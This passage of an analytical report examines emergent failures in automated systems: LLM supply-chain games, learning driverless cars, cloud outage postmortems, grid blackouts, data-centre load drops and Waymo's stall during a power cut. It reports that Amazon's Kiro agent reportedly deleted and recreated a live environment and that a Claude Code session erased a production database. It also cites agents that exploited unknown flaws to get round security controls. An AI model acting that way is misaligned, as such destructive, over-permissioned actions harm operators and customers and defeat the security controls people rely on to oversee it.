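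The swings were much larger in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a pilot with three small models. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the ratio rose to between 13 and 179 at the far end of the chain. A rule that passed each order on unchanged kept the ratio at or below 1, except when a simulated fire stopped the supplier. The agents tended to order nothing for several weeks and then order a large batch, although the game had no fixed cost per order to make batches worthwhile. They still filled at least 94% of customers' orders in every game.

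These ratios are very uncertain. When Amar replayed one game with the same model and the same customer demand, the factory's ratio went from 7 to 113. The games used only three demand patterns, each 12 weeks long. Some calls to the models also failed, and the software initially recorded each failure as an order for zero units, which exaggerated the swings.

Larger current models did better. Joo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and in normal weather all four kept the average ratio below 1 at every company. They reduced the swings that reached the factory and cost 18% to 52% less than the human-like rule. A simple rule that ordered up to a fixed stock level cost 4% less than Terra and 44% less than Sonnet. Model size could explain the difference from *MANGO Arena*, but so could the design of the games. Joo's agents saw a complete record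 of the game and knew the range of demand, and their customers waited for late goods, whereas in Amar's game unfilled orders were lost.

### A shared warning

Joo and colleagues then warned all four companies that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the import port for three days, and raised or lowered the probability as the storm approached. The warning tests herding directly because every company receives the same signal.

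Customers buy 4 units a day on average, so a three-day port closure deprives the importer of about 12 units, and a 50% chance of closure justifies roughly 6 units of extra stock. When the companies followed simple rules, the chain's expected cost barely changed if only the importer added this buffer, but rose by about 10% if all four companies did. The cost rose because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the port closed, leaving it short.

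Three of the four language models, Sol, Sonnet and Opus, ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as the rule that adds a buffer at the importer, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. Terra reacted about as much as the rule. The warning raised expected costs by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Sonnet took little account of goods already on their way, and its importer kept placing extra orders while the port was closed.

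The warning could have been useful, since a rule that added half the expected loss at the importer alone reduced costs by about 1%. The experiment used ten demand patterns, one typhoon, one wording of the instructions and low reasoning effort. It also gave the factory unlimited capacity and the importer no alternative port. An alternative port would probably make a closure less serious, but competition for scarce factory capacity could make herding worse.

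### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps brought automated route choice to ordinary drivers long before driverless cars. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) models a freeway with slower local roads beside it. With no app users, as in about 2005, most drivers stay on the freeway even when it is congested. As more drivers use apps, traffic moves to the local roads until, at about 17% app use, travel times on the alternative routes are equal. Each app user's shortcut is sensible, but together they put extra traffic on streets whose lights and stop signs were not designed for it. An equilibrium model like this leaves out accidents and drivers' daily changes of plan.

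*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) considers how apps can make a whole network less efficient, including cases where traffic backs up at the entrance. It assumes that drivers choose routes only to shorten their own trips, as in Braess's paradox.

Later work used route advice from real apps. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using travel demand from GPS records and routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. It varied the share of drivers who followed those routes. In light traffic, the apps reduced simulated carbon dioxide emissions. The paper also cites documented cases of local congestion linked to navigation apps, but these do not show whether a city gains or loses overall. To measure that on real streets, researchers would have to separate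 the apps' effect from other changes on the same roads.

### Cars that learn their routes

Driverless cars could learn routes from their own trips instead of relying on a navigation app's recommendations. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 cars that make the same trip every day. Each car can take a short road, where it must give way to other traffic, or a longer road with priority. The trip averages 53.1 seconds if all the cars take the short road and 65.9 seconds if they all take the long one. In both cases, no driver gains by switching alone.

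The researchers then replaced ten of the human drivers with cars that learned by trial and error to shorten their own trips. They tested seven learning algorithms for 8,000 simulated days. Only two, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on a stable choice.

| Average trip in seconds | Learning cars | Human drivers | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone starts on the short road** | | | |
| Human drivers only | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
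| The two algorithms that settled | 57.4–59.1 | 51.2–55.9 | 54.0–57.4 |
| The five that did not | 67.9–72.1 | 66.2–71.5 | 67.0–71.8 |
| **Everyone starts on the long road** | | | |
| Human drivers only | – | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| The two algorithms that settled | 69.9 | 62.5–62.6 | 65.9 |
| The five that did not | 77.5–84.2 | 60.2–61.1 | 68.5–71.3 |

The average for all cars is the fairest comparison, because the learning cars and the human drivers set off at different times. When learning never settled, both groups lost time if traffic had started on the short road. If it had started on the long road, the learning cars lost time and the human drivers saved a little.

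A single learning car always found the best route. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as four learning cars, because each car was trying to learn how fast a road was while the others kept changing their choices. Human reactions could also undo successful learning. When human drivers had a 10% chance of switching roads, IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but traffic that had started on the short road moved to the worse pattern, and the average trip time rose to 70–72 seconds.

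Every car had the same departure time and destination each day, there were no accidents, and there were only two routes, far fewer than in a real city. Psarou and colleagues expect the problems to grow in real traffic. A company would probably train its cars in a simulator rather than put the public through 22 years of trial and error, but the researchers respond that no simulator yet models human route choice well enough.

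Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, moved the experiment to the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. There the learning cars did shorten their trips, eventually averaging shorter trips than human drivers. When 40% of the cars in Ingolstadt learned selfishly, other drivers' travel times rose by 1.7%. This harm was far smaller than the losses of 26% or more in the two-road model when learning failed to settle from the short-road start.

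The researchers then changed what each car tried to achieve:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

The researchers measured the delay a car caused by simulating the same day again without it. With this reward, other drivers' travel times rose by only 1.1%, and the learning cars also travelled faster than they did with a selfish reward. Setting the weight β too high could help human drivers but slow the learning cars and traffic as a whole. A real fleet could not replay the day without one of its cars, so it would have to estimate the delay.

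The streets were more realistic than in the 2025 study, but demand, departure times and the available routes stayed the same every day. Human drivers also stopped learning once the driverless cars arrived, so the Ingolstadt figures leave out the human reactions that had pushed the two-road system into its worse pattern.

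## Incident reports from cloud and internet services

Cloud and internet services already run largely on automation, and operators often publish postmortems after big outages. Three failures in late 2025 differ in whether and how AI was involved. The largest did not involve AI. In another, the fault was in the data supplied to a machine-learning model, and in the third, an AI agent reportedly took the damaging action.

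### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its Northern Virginia region. The disruption lasted until the next afternoon. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down. The sequence below comes from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific.

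Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the addresses of machines. Two kinds of program keep the DNS records current. A Planner monitors the machines that distribute incoming traffic and regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one fails, but shortly before midnight two of them interfered with each other.

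1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address record.
3. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
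5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. All the addresses for DynamoDB in the region vanished, and the records were left in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, has a management program that must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server. The program needs DynamoDB to do this, so many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work and restarted the management machines. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

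New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network connections. An automatic health checker tested equipment before its connections were ready, removed it from service, and returned it when the next test succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the health checker, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity away from customers. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m.

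AWS describes only conventional automation, with no learned model. It calls the root cause a latent defect. A second age check just before each overwrite would probably have prevented the collision, so the start of the outage fits Gomez's view that unexpected behaviour is simply a bug. The later stages fit it less well, because the lease manager and the health checks were performing their normal functions under conditions that other services had created. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) concluded that automation had caused the outage and made recovery harder, and asked what would happen when AI agents amplified a problem in the same way.

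### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program) rather than a person, and customers can block requests with a bad score. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it considers. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

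According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC to give finer control over access. The change made more tables visible. The query that generates the feature file did not specify a database, so it returned duplicate entries and the file grew. The software that carries customers' traffic reserves memory for at most 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

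For customers on an older version, the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The fault was hard to diagnose because the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. Some of the team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they replaced it with an earlier version. A backlog of login attempts, increased by retries, then slowed the customer dashboard for almost another hour. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

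The model was a classifier inside a pipeline, and it worked normally. An ordinary list of blocked addresses could have caused the same crash if it had the same size limit and update schedule. The danger was that the bot detector was tightly coupled to everything else. A new file reached the whole network within minutes, and an error in one optional product could stop the software that all the traffic passed through. The updates were frequent because bots change quickly, and a detector with hand-written rules would have needed them too.

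### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had caused a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

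The report also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior employee described this outage and another recent one, which involved an assistant called Amazon Q Developer, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said that only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, had failed, in one region, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the newspaper that the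 engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. In its statement, Amazon did not say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment or how long the "brief" interruption lasted.

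If access control fully explains the incident, the remedy is the same as for any powerful tool, and the incident reveals little about AI. Simple programs also delete things they should not. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses.

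If the employees are right, permissions that are safe enough for an engineer may be unsafe for an agent that inherits them, and companies would need tighter limits for agents than for the people who run them. An engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated to delete a live system. Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose to delete the system and its permissions allowed it to. The main question is whether agents make such choices more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

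The Kiro incident is a weak example of emergent behaviour, since one drastic step by one agent explains most of the harm. The same is true of a better-documented case in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real, and instead of clearing up duplicates it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes.

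### Later incidents at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. In internal documents seen by CNBC, a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

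Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, which is a strained description. Human approval did not prevent the harm, since the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. The broader claim that AI-assisted changes had contributed to a trend rests on a document that Amazon has not published.

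In another incident, which had no reported connection with AI, AWS showed customers inflated estimates of their bills in July 2026, some above a quadrillion dollars. The Stack (2026) quotes AWS's explanation that a configuration change had stopped updates to the data used for converting units. Alarms detected the anomaly within eight minutes but did not stop the calculation or alert an engineer. Staff learned of the problem from customers more than four hours later.

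### Putting AI agents on call

Large online services always have an engineer on call, and automatic alerts can wake them at any hour. Some companies now want AI agents to respond first. AWS sells a product it advertises as an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer". At its general release, one of its architects argued that an engineer alerted at 2 a.m. routinely spends hours piecing together data from many sources (InfoQ, 2026).

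Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page a person only when they are stuck, with the evidence already assembled. Teams set their alerts to ignore weak signals, such as a slightly longer queue or a 3% slowdown, because someone would have to be woken to investigate them. An agent could look into all of these signals. Tane is building a company to sell this kind of service.

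The most detailed account of such a system in use is Anthropic's *Claude on call*. For several months, the company's model Claude has been the first responder when the systems that build and test Anthropic's software fail. Its median time to a first analysis is 14 minutes, and its quickest reports have identified the root cause in four minutes or less. Claude most often proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews and deploys. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the figures cover internal tools, where mistakes do not usually reach customers. The company acknowledges that Claude's first analysis is sometimes wrong but does not say how often.

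Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, answered Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He reasons that running a service means taking actions to keep it healthy, so an agent on call is a controller. Under Ashby's law, a controller has to be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. An agent's great complexity therefore suits it to such a general job, but also makes the whole system harder for people to understand when something goes wrong. Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour by complex controllers contributes to the worst failures, and cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

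He also argues that people can't understand agents the way they understand colleagues. His example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get round security controls while pursuing their tasks. He expects more capable models to behave in more complex ways, not more human ones.

Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but he worries that they will make an incident worse by trying and failing to resolve it. People will then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still changing things.

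None of the incidents above fits this forecast. The AWS outage of October 2025 comes closest, because the automatic failover kept removing working capacity until engineers turned it off. They could do that because it was a single known mechanism with a switch, whereas an agent with broad permissions could interfere in many more ways. The lease overload would also have been hard for an agent that learns from past incidents to handle, because AWS had no established way to recover from it.

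However, human responders can also be slow and mistaken. AWS's engineers tried several remedies for the lease overload before one worked, and Cloudflare's engineers spent about two hours on other explanations before they identified the feature file as the cause. An agent that tested many explanations at once might well have found the cause sooner.

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents may act without approval, and Tane is not consistent about this. He writes that an investigation should end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, but he also wants software that fixes what it can by itself. Anthropic's agents mostly propose changes, although a separate agent with one engineer's permissions can turn new features up or down automatically. Hochstein fears that agents could compete with engineers for control, which an agent that can only propose changes cannot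 do. It can still give bad advice, as at Amazon in March, and someone still has to wake up at 2 a.m. to approve its fixes.

### The limits of postmortems

Postmortems are most useful for establishing the order of events. For example, only AWS could have reconstructed the collision of the two Enactors. Outsiders can still check some of what an operator reports. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw Cloudflare's errors begin at about 11:30 and linked them to bot management, but relied on Cloudflare's own review for the root cause.

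Cloudflare writes in its detailed postmortem that about 60 features were in use and that the feature file grew to double its size or slightly more. Doubling 60 gives 120, well under the limit of 200, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference.

Companies also choose which failures to write about. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", and the Kiro outage was far too small to qualify. AWS reportedly wrote an internal postmortem, but the public knows of the case only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Small mistakes by agents are therefore likely to be missing from the public record, however common they are. Press coverage can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports of the Kiro outage, but several repeat the *Financial Times* story and one is Amazon's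 denial. The database's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, which is the point in dispute.

The company at fault also decides what to call the root cause, and it may have a commercial interest in that choice. Amazon sells Kiro and had set a target of 80% weekly use among its own staff. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says AWS is very good at admitting ordinary failures, but notes that Amazon published two rebuttals within three weeks after reporters mentioned AI. The anonymous employees may also have had motives of their own, because Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October.

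A postmortem that does not mention AI is also weak evidence that AI played no part. AWS traced its billing error to a configuration change but did not say who or what made the change. When agents write much of a company's code and settings, AI-related outages cannot be counted reliably from postmortems that omit this information.

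## Incident reports from power grids and driverless car fleets

After a large blackout, regulators and engineers from other grid companies usually investigate, so the public does not depend on the account of the company at fault. Their reports describe several cases of devices that worked correctly but still harmed the shared system, though AI's role was mostly indirect.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

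In 2005 and 2006 Germany began requiring small power plants on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, according to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 GW of solar power, about 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

Frequency rises when supply exceeds demand, so one solar plant that switches off helps slightly to correct a surplus. If all of them switch off together, they turn a small surplus into a large shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), put the capacity that could disappear at once at about 9 GW, while the reserve for the whole European grid could cover 3 GW. If a surplus of 2 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, losing those 9 GW would have left the grid 7 GW short.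 The frequency would then have fallen, and at 49.5 Hz a second group of plants, with up to 27 GW of capacity, was also set to switch off.

The devices herded without communicating, because they all responded to the same frequency threshold. This never caused a blackout. The frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during grid failures in 2003 and 2006, but solar capacity was still small.

Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart confirmed the danger in 2011, and in July 2012 the government ordered changes to about 400,000 existing solar plants by the end of 2014. Döring reports an estimated cost of €175 million and says that, in practice, only 8,500 to 11,000 plants could be changed each month, so the work would take three to four years, longer than the law allowed. Inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, which Clean Energy Wire says has been mandatory across Europe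 since 2018.

The case is evidence that such behaviour can sometimes be foreseen. Analysts mainly had to add up the capacity that shared one setting, but they did so late. The *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, estimated that roughly 35 GW of small plants in continental Europe already had unsuitable settings by the end of 2010.

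### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The account below follows ENTSO-E's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full 472-page report.

The cause was high voltage, which had never before led to a blackout of this kind in Europe. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise the voltage because they produce more reactive power than they absorb.

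In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so the reduction also cut their absorption at a time when more was needed to hold the voltage down.

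At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation that had also been absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds. Each plant's protection system kept that plant safe but raised the voltage for the others. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected and the grid had collapsed.

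The emergency schemes worked as designed but could not stop the voltage from rising. Their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls and disconnecting customers helps. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers tends to raise it further by lightening the load on the lines. Operators had equipment that lowers voltage by absorbing reactive power, but about 42% of its capacity was idle at 12:32. Staff had to switch it by hand, and they had turned some of it off minutes earlier because the oscillations had briefly made the voltage too low.

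Emergent behaviour is only part of the explanation. The renewable plants with fixed settings were following the rules, but some other plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and several conventional power stations gave less voltage support than Spain required. The rules also left almost no margin, because Spain allowed voltages up to 435 kV and required some generators to stay connected only up to that level.

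Early press coverage was much less careful. Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), published two days after the blackout, noted that many outlets had already blamed renewables with very little data. The expert panel had 49 members, and its leaders came from grid operators that the blackout had not affected. It published the facts after about five months and the causes after eleven. It found fault with how renewable plants controlled voltage, but also with conventional plants, manual switching and the voltage limits. It could not explain some of the disconnections among small wind and solar units. It also asked for a permanent data-sharing system so that legal negotiations would not delay the next inquiry.

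The panel's diagram of root causes includes no AI controller. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate panel had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia. Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any blackout to an AI controller. This is only mildly reassuring, because people and conventional automation still run most grids.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

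AI already affects power grids through the electricity it uses. The best-documented case is in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, an area with many data centres, and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Such switches normally try to reconnect a line in case the fault has cleared, and these tried three times at each end. The first two attempts were simultaneous. The fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit, and each time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

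| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres have backup supplies that take over the moment the voltage dips. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some owners had added a counter that detects repeated dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the data centre switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.

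Each rule makes sense on its own, since reconnecting a line restores service quickly after a brief fault, and repeated dips are a reasonable sign of an unreliable supply. NERC attributes most of the lost load to the interaction between the two rules. The utility's own equipment disconnected none of it. The consequences were mild. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to bring down a voltage that was 7% above normal.

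NERC does not say how much of the lost load came from AI computing. AI matters here mainly because it adds to the number and size of data centres.

A larger loss of load followed on 22 July 2026. According to preliminary findings from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in load raised the voltage, which made a second group of data centres switch too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two groups combined, and calls it the largest such event in its history. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

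In the second wave, the Virginia data centres were reacting to one another through the grid. When some disconnected, the voltage rose and caused others to disconnect. The same process occurred among generators in Iberia. The Virginia cascade stopped by itself, but no one has explained publicly how close it came to a third wave.

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs electrical systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries is far less risky for a data centre than losing power. The problem was that companies copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of nearly identical devices reacted together.

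Designs differ, however, which makes the total loss hard to predict. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a site in Ohio that stayed connected through four dips because its counter worked differently. A site in Virginia shed about a fifth of its load in one dip and all of it in another that was shallower but slightly longer.

### What regulators required in 2026

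In an alert on 4 May 2026, NERC directed grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings and model how the centres respond to faults. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the federal energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. NERC's board adopted the first standards on 26 October, including one that covers connection studies and the data that models need. These standards are not yet enforceable, and PJM does not expect minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

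Texas moved faster, and since 1 August 2026 its rules have required large loads to stay connected for a quarter of a second when the voltage falls to between 20% and 50% of normal. Each dip in July 2024 was that deep but lasted less than a third as long, so a data centre under the Texas rule would have had to stay connected through any single dip. But Cheerla and Yogarathnam list no Texas requirement on repeated dips, which set off the counters. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has proposed banning disconnections triggered by repeated reclosing.

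A data centre usually uses a simulation to show that it complies, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam found little reason to trust these simulations. In 160 documents, they found no case where a model of a particular data centre, fixed in advance, correctly predicted the centre's response to a new, measured disturbance. Two studies compared a standard model with real events, and both found a mismatch. One reviewer graded all the documents, so some of the grades may be debatable, but the lack of successful tests is still notable. A model checked one site at a time also cannot reproduce the second wave of July 2026.

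### Power swings from training

When companies train a large AI model, the training software determines when power use rises and falls. Tens of thousands of chips each process part of the data, then pause to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) contains power readings from a large training run. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute and can fall close to idle during an exchange. Each cycle takes from less than a second to tens of seconds.

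Chips in an AI training cluster pause together, so their power swings add up. If they paused at random times, the swings would largely cancel out. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 667 watts for each Nvidia H100 chip, including losses in the power supply. For 100,000 chips that comes to about 67 MW.

The timing of the swings may matter more than their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can cause a much larger oscillation. In the training run, most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. Regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other at less than one cycle a second, and neighbouring generators can do so at 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 cycles a second, and Choukse and colleagues warn that prolonged resonance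 could crack them. They cite an incident in January 2019, when one faulty power station in Florida drove an oscillation with swings of about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. The incident caused no serious disruption, but a large training run could cause larger swings.

Grid records show that such swings reach the network. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe about a year of measurements in which Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, recorded a pulse of about 0.4 cycles a second. Engineers first took it for an instability in the grid, but it came from a computing load whose power use rose and fell at that rate. The published evidence for physical damage is much weaker, and the resonance argument rests mostly on calculation.

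Choukse and colleagues compared three remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives chips meaningless calculations during pauses | Slows training by up to 5% and wastes energy |
| Minimum power in the chip | Makes each chip keep drawing power during pauses | 10.5% more energy in a simulation, at the highest setting |
| Batteries or capacitors in each rack | Charge during pauses and discharge during computation | Expensive extra equipment |

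The chip setting alone cannot meet a strict limit, because it still lets power vary by at least 20% of the chips' rated power. A 100 MW training run could swing by 20 MW when a utility might allow 10. Southern Company, a US utility, already limits variation at any one frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second to 10 MW. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with one of the other methods, and adding a monitor that slows or disconnects computers if a dangerous frequency appears. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster, which suggests that companies can solve the problem if they pay for the extra electricity.

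### Waymo's cars in San Francisco

Driverless cars are an example in which the AI components make the decisions themselves. In 2024 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, added a feature that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it. It worked well on the street, but in a San Francisco car park that Waymo used, the cars kept reversing near one another, and their honking woke the neighbours through the night. Waymo said it had not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and it changed the software.

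On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

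Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explained what had happened. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Occasionally it also sends the company a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, and requests came in faster than the company could answer them. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

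Waymo did not publish its request numbers, but an invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. If a team can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 20, a car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 150 a minute, 500 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. The rule was safe for one car but failed when too many cars needed the same help at the same time.

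A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if the support system treats every car as a separate case. The blockage resembled the deadlock of two warehouse robots in a narrow aisle, but it also held up human drivers behind the cars.

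During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then promised to revise its emergency plans and train more first responders, and began updating the whole fleet so that cars would receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. The update should shorten queues by reducing the number of requests, but because every car would receive the same information, a wrong or outdated report of a power cut could make the whole fleet less cautious at once.

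There is much less public evidence about the gridlock than about the grid failures. Waymo said the main causes were the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights, which is plausible, but it did not say how many of its cars stopped, for how long, or whether they delayed any emergency vehicles. The videos show where some of the cars stood, but not whether they were waiting for an answer or stuck in traffic.

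## Incident counts and the November 2026 outages

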